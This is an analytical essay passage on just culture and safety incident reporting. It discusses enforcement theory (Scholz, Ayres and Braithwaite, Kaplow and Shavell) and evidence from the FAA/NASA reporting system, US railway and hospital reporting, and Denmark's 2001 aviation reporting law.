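A just culture requires somebody to decide where each case falls. Dekker, then at Lund University's School of Aviation, argues that culpability is a judgement people make after the event, and that a decision tree cannot determine it from the act alone. Each step in Reason's tree involves judgement. Pilots and nurses constantly adapt written procedures to real conditions, so someone must decide when an adaptation becomes a violation. Legal definitions of negligence refer to reasonable care, so someone must also decide what care was reasonable.

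The people who judge culpability may also have something to lose. An airline that blamed the Nairobi co-pilot for his medicine would not have to ask whether its crews felt able to call in sick abroad. Dekker notes that a regulator whose poor oversight contributed to an incident may have an interest in seeing an individual prosecuted. A disciplinary board may sacrifice a member of the profession to keep the courts from getting involved. In the foreword to the GAIN report, Reason says that only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events are judged culpable, but that figure comes from aviation organisations, which have interests of their own.

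Courts are more independent, but a criminal trial addresses a narrower question, whether the defendant is guilty. Dekker describes a British surgeon who faced manslaughter charges in New Zealand after three patients died during or soon after his operations. A professional college had already found that he managed seven cases incompetently. The surgeon testified that he had only medical students to help him operate. One could see the deaths as a crime, but also as a failure of training, hospital staffing or the checks on surgeons arriving from abroad.

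Even someone who rejects Dekker's view of culpability, and thinks flying drunk is wrong whoever judges it, can accept that it is hard to predict how less clear-cut cases will be judged. This uncertainty is enough to discourage reporting. A controller who sees a one in ten chance that a panel will call a lapse gross negligence may stay silent, because that finding could end their career. Dekker therefore wants organisations to settle in advance who decides and to involve people who do the same work, and Reason also suggests a "jury" of peers. Peers understand the job, but they may be lenient with a colleague, and victims' families are not represented on the panel.

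Families may also learn less when the law protects reports. Dekker concedes that such protection can shut out patients and relatives who are not vindictive. A confidential safety review would have offered little to the relatives who pursued Air France and Airbus for 17 years.

Dekker argues that a system without blame can still hold people to account. Someone who has caused harm can explain what happened and help to prevent a recurrence, and Dekker thinks people do less of both when they expect punishment. The third edition of Dekker's book *Just Culture* contrasts this restorative approach with a retributive one. Investigators in a retributive inquiry ask which rule someone broke and what the penalty should be, while those in a restorative inquiry ask who was hurt, what those people need and who is obliged to provide it. The people hurt can include the staff involved, whom specialists call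 second victims.

Turner, Dekker and colleagues (2022) report that a restorative approach significantly improved the inclusion of the people affected, the experience of second victims and the quality of recommendations. Dekker advocates the approach. None of these outcomes shows that fewer patients came to harm. The approach also relies on the organisation to tell the truth, so families who don't trust an airline to do that will still want an independent body that can compel it to answer.

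## The case for graduated enforcement

Graduated enforcement means starting with persuasion and moving to harsher sanctions only if a company does not cooperate. Its supporters accept that most incidents are honest mistakes, but they expect some companies to exploit a trusting regulator. Hiding an incident is the most damaging way to exploit a regulator that depends on reports, so they would punish concealment most severely.

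### Answering like with like

The political scientist John Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, uses game theory to explain why this mixture can work even if companies and regulators care only about their own interests. He starts from two pollution cases in California. In one district, a manufacturer changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent. The change cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another district, a company fought the agency for years over a similar rule, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could.

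Scholz put rough figures on these two outcomes and on two hypothetical ones, in which one side cooperates and the other exploits it. The table gives the company's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution, which is what the agency wants.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Company evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

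In a single year, evading saves the company $1 million whatever the agency does, and strict enforcement gains the agency 25 tons whatever the company does. If both follow this reasoning, they end up at $3 million and 75 tons, and both would have done better by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative company in California had to develop its new process without formal approval, and the agency had to trust the company's estimates of the results. The company reported its progress in formal letters, but the agency would discuss it only by phone.

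The sums change if the two sides expect to deal with each other for years. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat. It is flexible in the first year, and after that it responds to whatever the company did the year before. Let w be the value today of a dollar that the company will pay next year. Complying every year costs the company 2/(1 − w) million dollars in total. Evading every year costs $1 million at first and $3 million in each later year, or 1 + 3w/(1 − w). Complying is cheaper when

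w > 1/2.

Scholz estimates w at about 0.8 for a typical company, based on a cost of capital of 20 percent. At that value, complying costs $10 million in total and evading costs $13 million. Evading once and then reforming also costs more than complying. The company saves $1 million at first, but the next year it pays $4 million instead of $2 million while it regains the agency's trust.

The agency also has to forgive, because a company that had cheated once would have no reason to stop if the agency would never cooperate with it again. Under tit for tat, the company can return to paying $2 million after one expensive year.

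A company close to bankruptcy may cheat anyway, because it cares little about later years. The agency also has to find out what the company did before it can respond, and Scholz treats slow discovery as a longer wait between rounds. If discovery takes two years, w, the weight the company gives the next round, falls from 0.8 to 0.64. By the same arithmetic, it falls to 0.41 if discovery takes four years, and evasion then costs the company less than compliance.

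### The enforcement pyramid

An agency that plays tit for tat has only two settings, flexible and strict. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, propose a series of steps between them. They draw the steps as a pyramid because regulators should use the lowest ones most often. Suppose an inspector finds that a plant has stopped testing its gas alarms. In their main example, the response has six levels:

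1. The inspector explains the danger and persuades the managers to test the alarms. Most cases should end here.
2. If the managers do nothing, the regulator sends a warning letter.
3. If they ignore the letter, the plant pays a civil fine.
4. If the fine doesn't work, the regulator seeks a criminal prosecution.
5. If the plant still refuses, the regulator shuts it down or suspends its licence for a time.
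6. As a last resort, the regulator revokes the licence permanently.

When the plant complies, the regulator moves back down. The top two levels also work against companies that are too stubborn or incompetent for any fine to influence, because a plant without a licence can't operate.

Intermediate penalties make a regulator's threats believable. Some regulators have no effective power except to withdraw a licence, and a broadcaster knows that no regulator will take a television station off the air over a minor breach. Rising penalties also discourage stalling, because without them a company can often save money by negotiating for as long as possible before it complies.

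Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe a regulator's harshest sanctions are, the less often it will need to use them. They cite a survey of 96 Australian regulators, which found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The country's central bank, for example, could take over other banks, and commentators described the broadcasting tribunal's methods as "regulation by raised eyebrows". But the survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and an agency that never uses its powers may be either respected or too close to the industry.

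Braithwaite's fieldwork offers better evidence for why regulators should start with persuasion. He and his colleagues watched nursing home inspections and interviewed managers. Managers who cared mainly about residents, rather than money, resented inspectors who treated them as suspects. Friendly inspectors also learned more. In almost every inspection the researchers watched in the United States and Australia, at least one staff member gave the inspectors a useful tip. Some directors of nursing and coal mine safety managers took an inspector aside to describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix.

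Ayres and Braithwaite think people pass on such information partly because it is right and partly because they expect those who cooperate to be punished last. The second motive disappears if the regulator never punishes anyone. This explanation is an interpretation of what the researchers saw, and they did not test it against inspectorates that only persuade or only punish.

### Whether regulators can climb it

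Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found the pyramid's gradual escalation difficult to carry out. He suggests that the idea appeals to them partly because it gives a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they want, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works.

Escalation takes staff, lawyers and time. In the figures Scholz cites, OSHA had one inspector for every 1,515 workplaces, while the US Food and Drug Administration's food storage and processing division had one for every 77 sites. An inspector who rarely returns to a plant can't respond to what its managers did last year. Ford, in *Macro- and Micro-Level Effects on Responsive Financial Regulation*, lists inadequate regulatory staffing and capacity among the causes of the financial system's near-collapse in 2008.

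Some regulators bluff when their penalties are weak. British water pollution inspectors could threaten only trivial fines, so they stressed the humiliation of appearing in court and gave the impression that prosecution was inevitable. That may work until a company with good lawyers calls the bluff. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian broadcasting tribunal weakened his own agency's position by calling it a "toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation.

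Politics can stop a regulator from escalating even when it has the money. In Scholz's game, if politicians reward leniency and their support is worth more to the agency than the 25 tons it gains from strictness, the agency will be flexible whatever the company does, and the company will evade every year. Pressure for strictness can do equal damage. If campaigners punish every sign of flexibility, the agency will enforce every rule whatever the company does, and the company will have nothing to gain from complying.

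One reply is to bring in other enforcers. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups information about deals between regulators and companies, and let them act against violators directly. Because industry could win over these groups too, Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to replace them. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, concedes that severe sanctions are expensive and demand a capable state. For countries that lack one, he proposes that regulators enlist a growing network of allies as a case escalates. He also suggests letting whistleblowers bring cases themselves and keep 25 percent of the penalty.

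A bounty is little help with near misses that only the people involved know about.

### What a confession should cost

Two Harvard law professors calculated what penalty would persuade violators to come forward themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start from Becker's model. As before, F is the fine and p the chance of discovery. Let r be a smaller penalty for those who report. A company that has already broken the rule can pay r for certain or stay silent and pay pF on average. It reports if

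r < pF.

The company first has to decide whether to break the rule. Without the offer, it does so if its gain exceeds pF, and with the offer, it does so if its gain exceeds r. If the regulator sets r just below pF, the two thresholds are almost the same, and so is the number of violations. But violators now report themselves, and the regulator no longer has to look for them.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 companies break a rule, and inspectors check 5 percent of all companies. Their 500 inspections catch about 50 violators. If the regulator sets r, the fine for a self-reported violation, just below pF, the expected fine for an unreported one, all 1,000 violators come forward. Inspectors then check 5 percent of the remaining 9,000 companies, which takes 450 inspections, and the regulator knows about every violation. Inspectors must keep checking companies that report nothing, because violators come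 forward to avoid the risk of being caught.

The penalty for reporting has to fall with the chance of discovery. The table assumes a fine of $1 million.

| Chance of discovery | Highest penalty that still brings in a report | Discount on the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | just under $500,000 | 50% |
| 5% | just under $50,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | just under $1,000 | 99.9% |

If a regulator halves the fine for self-reporters, only companies that think they are more likely than not to be caught will report. Kaplow and Shavell think many real discounts are too small for this reason. When discovery is very unlikely, companies will report only if they are offered near-complete immunity.

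A regulator gives up very little deterrence by granting such immunity, because at a 0.1 percent chance of discovery the $1 million fine was an expected penalty of only $1,000. Nobody can hide a crash, so waiving the fine after one would remove almost all of its deterrent effect. This is a good reason to exclude accidents from immunity, as the FAA's reporting programme for pilots does.

A heavier penalty for concealment lets the regulator charge companies more for violations they report. If hiding a violation raises the total penalty from $1 million to $4 million, the regulator can charge just under $200,000 for a reported violation when the chance of discovery is 5 percent, but only just under $4,000 when it is 0.1 percent. Severe concealment penalties are most useful when the regulator has a reasonable chance of finding what companies hide.

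Companies may also know more about their own chances of being caught than the regulator does. If reporting costs $50,000, a company that thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being caught will come forward, and one that thinks the chance is 1 percent will not. The regulator therefore misses the events it is least likely to discover in any other way. Kaplow and Shavell would also make the discount for confessing depend on timing, with a large one for someone who confesses before the police have much evidence and a small one for someone who waits until they have plenty.

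### Costs the regulator cannot waive

Kaplow and Shavell's calculation applies only to people who know they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that a company may not realise that a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. Similarly, some hospital staff did not recognise harm to their patients.

The calculation also covers a single penalty. A company that reports may face lawsuits, bad publicity or a second regulator, and a pilot may face an angry employer. Let L be the total of these other costs, and assume they are the same whether the company reports or the regulator finds the event. The company now reports only if r + L < p(F + L). Even if the regulator waives its own penalty completely, this requires

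L < pF/(1 − p).

With a $1 million fine, L must stay below about $52,600 if the chance of discovery is 5 percent, and below about $1,001 if it is 0.1 percent. A single lawsuit could easily cost more than either amount. For events that are hard to discover, immunity from the regulator may therefore not be enough without confidentiality, which keeps L low.

Reports also cost money to process. Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting saves money only if pc > (1 − p)d, where c is the cost of an inspection and d is the cost of handling a report and its penalty. If an inspection costs $20,000 and p is 0.1 percent, the regulator saves only $20 per report, which would hardly cover the cost of reading it. The best reason to collect reports of near misses is what other operators can learn from them. A warning about the approach to Dulles, for example, would have been worth far more than the cost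 of an inspection. Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves out this benefit, though they mention that early notice of a toxic spill can help limit the damage.

Regulators also have to be careful how they use reports. In Scholz's second example, a company will cooperate if its w is above 0.67. If the agency gets better at finding problems at cooperative companies but not at evasive ones, the threshold rises to 0.92, and the typical company, with a w of 0.8, does better by evading. A safety regulator could make the same mistake if it responded to each report by inspecting that company more closely than competitors that don't report.

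## Does protection from punishment bring in more reports?

The FAA has changed what it promises people who report incidents several times since 1968. It offered immunity and then withdrew it, collected reports itself and then gave the job to NASA, and later narrowed the immunity while NASA continued to protect reporters' names. Nobody planned these changes as experiments, and other things changed at the same time, but comparing the periods gives some idea of whether protection brings in reports and which part of it matters.

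### Immunity from the agency that punishes

The FAA had invited pilots to report near midair collisions since 1959, but it believed that many stayed silent because they had broken a rule and feared punishment. On 1 January 1968 it began a one-year study that offered immunity, on terms described in its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968). If anyone involved in a near miss reported it, the FAA would take no action against any of the pilots, controllers or others involved, even if its own investigation uncovered a violation. The policy made no exception for recklessness. Reporters could ask the FAA to keep their names from the public, but the FAA would know who they were.

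Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post by a former controller, reproduces the FAA's official chronology of what came next. In July 1969 the FAA announced that most of the hazardous near misses had occurred in crowded airspace near large airports, where aircraft under air traffic control mixed with others flying by sight. Two weeks later the NTSB published a study of the 38 midair collisions of 1968, most of which had occurred in uncrowded airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Perhaps near misses and collisions tend to happen in different places. But pilots at small airfields may also have reported fewer of their near misses, or never seen the other aircraft, in which case immunity could not have brought in a report.

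The FAA extended the policy to the end of 1971 to measure the effect of the changes it was making after the study, as it explained in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). It then let the immunity lapse because, according to the chronology, later data had only confirmed the 1969 findings. The FAA still invited reports in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) and promised a "positive rather than disciplinary" response.

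Eisenbraun (1980) gives the fullest history of this period in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. He writes that reports fell dramatically after the FAA revoked immunity, until the system was useless and the FAA abandoned it. This would be strong evidence for immunity if the size of the fall were known, but Eisenbraun gives no yearly counts, and he takes the claim from a 1979 congressional hearing at which aviation organisations were defending a later immunity policy. He also writes that the immunity lasted about a year, but according to the FAA's own circulars it lasted four. The FAA cancelled its postage-free report form on the day the immunity expired, which is likely to have reduced reporting too. Reports probably did fall, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the fall was due to fear of punishment.

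Britain considered the same idea and turned it down. In May 1971 Norman Tebbit, a member of parliament and former airline pilot, asked the government to suspend discipline for a trial period to find out how many near misses there were. According to Hansard (1971), the minister, Anthony Grant, replied that there was no evidence that the possibility of discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit said controllers had told him that it deterred them. Neither man had much evidence, since Grant could not say how many reports had come in the year before.

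### The same immunity with a different recipient

Before TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain, killing 92 people, a task force of senior pilots had recommended an incident reporting programme to the US transport secretary. The task force thought anonymity, and possibly immunity, would be fundamental to the programme's success. The crash made the matter urgent. Another crew had earlier narrowly missed the same mountain and reported it to United Airlines' new internal programme, according to NASA's *ASRS*.

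In May 1975 the FAA started collecting reports on a much wider range of hazards. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in an incident filed a report within five days, the FAA would waive discipline for everyone involved, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes and accidents. It also promised to protect names as far as the law allowed if the reporter asked in writing, but the reports went to an office at FAA headquarters.

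Few people used the new programme. Pilots who had taken part in the earlier near-miss study believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they gave it, and most aviation organisations opposed the programme. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, wanted a third party to process the reports and protect the reporters.

They had some reason for suspicion. After the controllers' strike of 1981, when the government dismissed about three quarters of its controllers, the FAA often cited a falling number of near-miss reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, describes how a consumer group obtained pilots' raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the national database. The FAA then raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589. On the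 corrected figures, near-miss reports had risen every year since 1982. The undercount may have been carelessness, because the FAA had counted only reports that its inspectors had investigated, and some never reached Washington.

NASA, which studies how pilots make mistakes but cannot suspend a licence, took over on 15 April 1976. The aviation organisations agreed to recommend the new Aviation Safety Reporting System to their members after the FAA accepted small changes, such as keeping the names of airlines out of the database. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* counts 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The system was soon receiving more than 5,000 a year, though its designers had expected 2,000. Eisenbraun describes the increase as roughly tenfold, which would mean the FAA had been getting perhaps 500 or 600 a year.

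The immunity had hardly changed. People reporting to NASA had the same five days to file, and the FAA waived discipline for the same people with the same exceptions. So the immunity can't explain the tenfold jump, although the organisations' support probably explains part of it.

### What NASA does with a report

William Reynard ran the system from 1980 to 1996. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, and Eisenbraun describe the handling of a paper report in much the same way:

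1. The reporter describes the incident on a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details.
2. A lawyer or pilot reads it on arrival. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the name attached. Those reporters lose both confidentiality and immunity.
3. Reports of urgent hazards go to the front of the queue.
4. An analyst who knows that branch of aviation studies the report and may telephone the reporter. In 1979 about one report in six called for this, and the analysts reached about 70 percent of the people they tried.
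5. The analyst stamps the strip with the date and posts it back, then removes the names of people, companies and aircraft from the report. NASA's goal was to do this within 72 hours.
6. The analyst records what contributed to the incident and what kept it from becoming an accident. A second analyst checks the work before it goes into the database.
7. If the report points to a hazard that somebody could fix, NASA sends an alert to the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer.

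Analysts are not allowed to contact anyone else to check whether a report is true. This protects the reporter, but it also means the accounts in the database are unverified.

One report came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. The controller told him he could descend to 3,500 feet and gave him a heading to steer. He grew worried about the mountains and asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. Only after landing did he find out that he had been responsible for avoiding the ground, because he was flying under visual rules. It was the second report of its kind, and together the two suggested a pattern. NASA passed this on to the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas.

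Few reports lead to an alert like this. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Most of the other reports are useful only when researchers search the database for patterns.

### The dispute over "blanket immunity"

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity means that the FAA can't use the report, or anything it learns from the report, to punish anyone. Transactional immunity means that the FAA won't punish a person for the event, even if it learns of the event from another source. People who reported to NASA originally had both, and the transactional immunity covered everyone involved in the event, whoever had filed the report.

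FAA head Langhorne Bond announced in March 1979 that he would abolish the transactional immunity and keep the rest of the reporting system. He complained of "blanket immunity" for offences committed in full public view. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they thought they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought little would be lost if the system collapsed, since his regional directors unanimously told him they had learned nothing useful from it.

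Critics challenged his figures. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. In another 40 percent, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA looked at about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of those cases the waiver did not apply, so the FAA could have gone ahead but apparently didn't know it.

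John O'Donnell, the president of the pilots' union, said that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then let the FAA build a case on it. Bond had not proposed that, since NASA would still have kept the reports to itself. But Burton asked whether the FAA could count on ordinary pilots to see the difference. If pilots distrust a regulator, its promise of protection will bring in fewer reports than the wording would suggest.

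They compromised. From 1 July 1979 the waiver protected only the person who filed. The FAA would complete its investigation and could record a violation, but it would not fine the reporter or suspend the licence if four conditions held:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
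- The person could prove that they had sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation.

The compromise at first counted any violation since 1975, and the FAA later shortened the period to five years. Since the end of 2011, the ten days can run from when the person found out about the violation, or should have, according to a magazine article quoted by the forum user douglas393 in *NASA reports*. Reynard thought the tighter waiver probably saved the system, because the FAA would eventually have cancelled the broad one and the programme with it.

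### Which protection did the work

The table puts the periods side by side.

| Period | Who escaped punishment | Who received reports | Who could learn the reporter's name | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 | Everyone involved in a reported near miss | FAA | FAA; the public, unless the reporter objected | No yearly counts |
| 1972–75 | Nobody, though the FAA promised a "positive" response | FAA | FAA | Fell sharply, by later testimony |
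| 1975–76 | Everyone involved, with exceptions | FAA | FAA; others, unless the reporter objected | Few |
| 1976–79 | Everyone involved, with exceptions | NASA | NASA, briefly | Over 5,000 a year |
| Since 1979 | The reporter only, under four conditions | NASA | NASA, briefly | 32,000 a year by 1997; over 10,000 a month by 2026 |

Reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over receiving them in 1976, with the immunity unchanged. A compromise in 1979 narrowed the immunity while NASA remained the recipient, and there is no sign of lasting damage to reporting. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, most of them from pilots. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. An independent recipient seems to have mattered more than how widely the immunity applied.

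The effect of an independent recipient is harder to separate from that of confidentiality, because pilots got both on the same day. The FAA had also promised to protect names in 1975. But a pilot who wrote to the FAA had to trust the people who might punish him not to use his report against him, whereas NASA had no reason to do so. Reynard calls use immunity and confidentiality intertwined for the same reason.

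Nobody has tested the NASA system without any waiver, though Bond's original plan would have done so. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. Other countries, including Denmark, later wrote protections for reporters into law.

Some of the growth in reports since 1979 comes from a change in the rules. Under the old waiver, one report protected the whole crew. Now the captain and the first officer each need their own, so a single incident can produce two or more. Eisenbraun predicted in 1980 that this could keep the totals up while changing what was in the reports. There are also more flights. Flight attendants, who hardly appear in the early counts, sent 1,302 reports in February 2026.

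### Filing as insurance

Many pilots know the NASA form as "Get Out of Jail Free", which is also the title of an episode of the aviation podcast Ready for Takeoff. As in the previous section, p is the chance of discovery, F is the penalty and L is the other losses from discovery. A pilot who stays silent can expect to lose p(F + L). A pilot who files can expect to lose only pL, because the report doesn't make discovery any more likely and the FAA waives F if it finds out some other way. Filing therefore saves pF and takes a few minutes, so even a pilot who thinks the FAA will almost certainly never hear of the event has reason to do it.

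This is close to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend for events that are hard to discover, except that pilots report to NASA rather than to the enforcer. The system is meant to work through self-interest, but it gives pilots a reason to file without giving them a reason to be candid. The stamped strip proves only that a report exists. A vague or flattering account would protect the pilot about as well as an honest one, and NASA's analysts aren't allowed to check.

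Against this worry, Reynard pointed out that people admitted human error in more than 70 percent of reports, usually in detail. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he ran the system and anyone filing for protection has to mention an error anyway. The 175 matches from 1978 are also ambiguous. Critics of Bond's plan took them, about 3 percent of a year's reports, as proof that hardly anyone was using the system to escape punishment, but people can file for protection before they know whether they will need it.

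The mix of people filing reports is more revealing. In the early years, controllers sent almost as many reports as pilots (44.5 percent versus 47.5 percent). The first column below applies those shares to 5,000 reports a year, and the other columns use monthly figures from NASA (1996) and NASA's 2026 newsletter.

| Reports a month | 1976–79, roughly | March 1996 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
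| Pilots | 200 | 2,452 | 6,113 |
| Controllers | 185 | 83 | 266 |
| Everyone else | 35 | 33 | 2,467 |

By 1996 pilots were filing about twelve times as many reports as before, while controllers were filing fewer than half as many. Pilots are the ones with a licence suspension to avoid. The controllers' union had warned in 1979 that its members would hesitate to describe an incident if their report no longer protected the pilots involved. That could explain the decline in controllers' reports, but so could the mass dismissals of 1981, and one month of data is weak evidence of a trend. I don't think this proves that pilots care only about their licences, but the figures would probably look different if everyone reported out of public spirit.

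Even a large number of reports does not mean that most events are reported. NASA warns that the voluntary reports its system receives are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. NASA also interviewed some 25,000 pilots, promising them anonymity. According to SmarterTravel's summary of an Associated Press story, NASA found that near-collisions and runway interference were far more common than anyone had recognised. By then pilots had been able to report in confidence for about three decades.

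A report is of little use if nobody acts on it. Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) describes how Congress added ten daily flights at Reagan National in 2024, apparently unaware of FAA data on dozens of near misses there. The collision over the Potomac followed in January 2025.

### Airlines and railways

By the early 2000s individual airlines were running aviation safety action programmes, under rules agreed by the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union. Pilots report to their own company, and the FAA gives them limited immunity. A separate FAA policy covers airlines that disclose their own violations. An airline learns more from these reports than from a national database because it knows its own routes, aircraft and training, and it can fix problems directly.

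NASA lists several weaknesses of airline-run reporting programmes, though it has an interest in the comparison because it runs the national one. Fear of lawsuits can distort what people write and how the company investigates, and an airline may be tempted to bury a report that makes it look worse than a competitor. What the airline learns also stays inside the company unless it chooses to share it, as was the case at United in 1974. Most of the airline programmes therefore supported sending their reports to NASA as well, so that the rest of the industry could learn from them.

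US railways began trying a similar arrangement in 2007. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System lets railway workers report unsafe events to a neutral body, originally the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and now NASA. Under agreements for each site, both the employer and the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, waive punishment on set conditions. The neutral body removes names and passes the report to a peer review team of workers, managers and regulators, who look for root causes and recommend a fix. The Federal Railroad Administration began with sites at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak.

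Unlike aviation's scheme, the railway scheme has been evaluated on outcomes other than the number of reports. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* reports that derailments fell by about 15 percent at one of the four railways, and that all nine measures of safety culture in a survey of its employees improved. This is encouraging, but it is only one site, and other changes at the railway may have contributed. The agency paid for both the scheme and the evaluation. If the scheme did cause the improvement, the peer review teams may deserve as much credit as the immunity, since the reported hazards still had to be fixed.

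The regulator made the scheme a permanent initiative in 2014. In the most recent evaluation (Federal Railroad Administration, 2026), researchers collected the views of safety managers and peer review team members at a large freight railway and turned them into advice for others. The advice is useful to a railway that wants to join, but the evaluation provides little evidence on whether workers report more honestly.

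### Hospitals, where fear was not the main obstacle

Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation. The best measure of the result comes from a 2012 study by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Its reviewers had already found that 13.5 percent of a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 suffered serious harm from their care, such as a longer stay, permanent disability or death, and that another 13.5 percent suffered temporary harm. The office then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on those events. It could therefore compare the number of events reported with the total number found, a total that almost nobody has in aviation.

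All 189 hospitals it surveyed had a reporting system, but the systems had captured only the 14 percent of events already mentioned. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, according to HealthExec's *OIG*.

Hospital administrators said that staff had not reported 62 percent of all the events because they had not thought of them as something to report. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Fear may account for some of that 25 percent, and a frightened nurse would not confide in an administrator. But even if fear explained all of it, neither immunity nor a penalty for concealment would bring in reports of the other 62 percent. Harm to a patient can look like part of the illness, so it can be harder to recognise than an aircraft's near collision with a mountain.

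Reports to outside authorities were even rarer. *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*, a companion study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, looked at state reporting systems. According to HealthExec, about 12 percent of the events met a state's criteria for reporting, and hospitals reported about 1 percent. Most of the unreported events had never entered the hospitals' own systems, so hospitals could not pass them on.

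The 2008 figures aren't a fair test of aviation-style protection. A 2005 federal law keeps reports that hospitals share with approved patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but the rules implementing it came a few months too late for these patients. The follow-up study is a better test because it covers patients discharged in October 2018, when the protection was nearly ten years old. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* gives a sample of 299 harm events among 770 patients. As the first section described, hospitals still missed about half of the events, most often because staff didn't regard them as harm.

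Hospital reports also differ from aviation reports in who receives them. They normally go to the employer, who can discipline the reporter and may have to defend a lawsuit. Staff also see little come of their reports. Of the 40 reported events in the 2012 study, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change in policy. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results, which is why NASA returns the strip within days, with a thank-you letter and its latest safety newsletter. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes on patient safety, credits the aviation system with a central part in the airlines' safety record, but argues in *Another Look* that hospitals were wrong to embrace incident reporting so unquestioningly.

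In 2012 the inspector general recommended that two federal health agencies draw up a common list of events for hospitals to report. In 2025 it asked the same agencies to agree on what counts as harm.

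## Do prosecutions of individuals silence their colleagues?

The FAA's waiver protects a pilot only from punishment by the FAA. In much of Europe, a pilot or controller who makes a dangerous mistake can also be prosecuted, sometimes even when nobody was hurt. Safety specialists use the term "chilling effect" when colleagues then stay silent about their own mistakes because they have seen or fear punishment. After one trial, a regulator could receive hundreds fewer reports.

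Around 2001, Denmark passed a law to protect people who report incidents, while Dutch prosecutors put three air traffic controllers on trial. Officials in both countries published figures on what happened to reporting.

### Denmark's law of 2001

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to release the contents of incident reports. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a talk by one of its directors. Christensen mentions no trial, so fear of publicity may have been enough to halve reporting.

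GAIN recounts that in 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association said on prime-time television that controllers did not report incidents because they feared sanctions, especially when they were partly to blame for letting two aircraft get too close. A parliamentary committee asked the industry to present its case, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

Danish law requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report listed events, and the state can fine those who don't. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), someone who reports within 72 hours can't be prosecuted or disciplined, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaking the promise of confidentiality is an offence, and journalists can't obtain the reports under freedom of information law. At Naviair, which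 runs Danish air traffic control, reports go into a locked compartment that only safety investigators can open. The investigators give managers a name only in cases of incompetence, gross negligence or substance abuse.

In Denmark, if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller stays protected only by reporting it too. Controllers therefore have the most reason to report when somebody else saw what happened. In terms of the earlier formula, Denmark cut the fine for a reported event to zero and added a penalty for concealment.

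Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, gave the counts that GAIN reproduces. Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it, 65 times as many. In the earlier year they reported 15 losses of separation (aircraft closer together than the rules allow) and apparently nothing else. In the later year they reported 40 to 50 losses of separation, about three times as many. The other 930 or so reports that year covered events that the new rules obliged controllers to report, such as equipment failures and aircraft straying from their clearances.

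Pilots offer a better comparison, because they had already been filing reports without protection from prosecutors or the press. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says their reports rose by more than 75 percent over the first two years. Even this increase had several possible causes, because the legal duty to report took effect at the same time as the protections. Naviair also held briefings for its controllers, let them report electronically and set up a department with six investigators who shared their findings with the people who filed reports.

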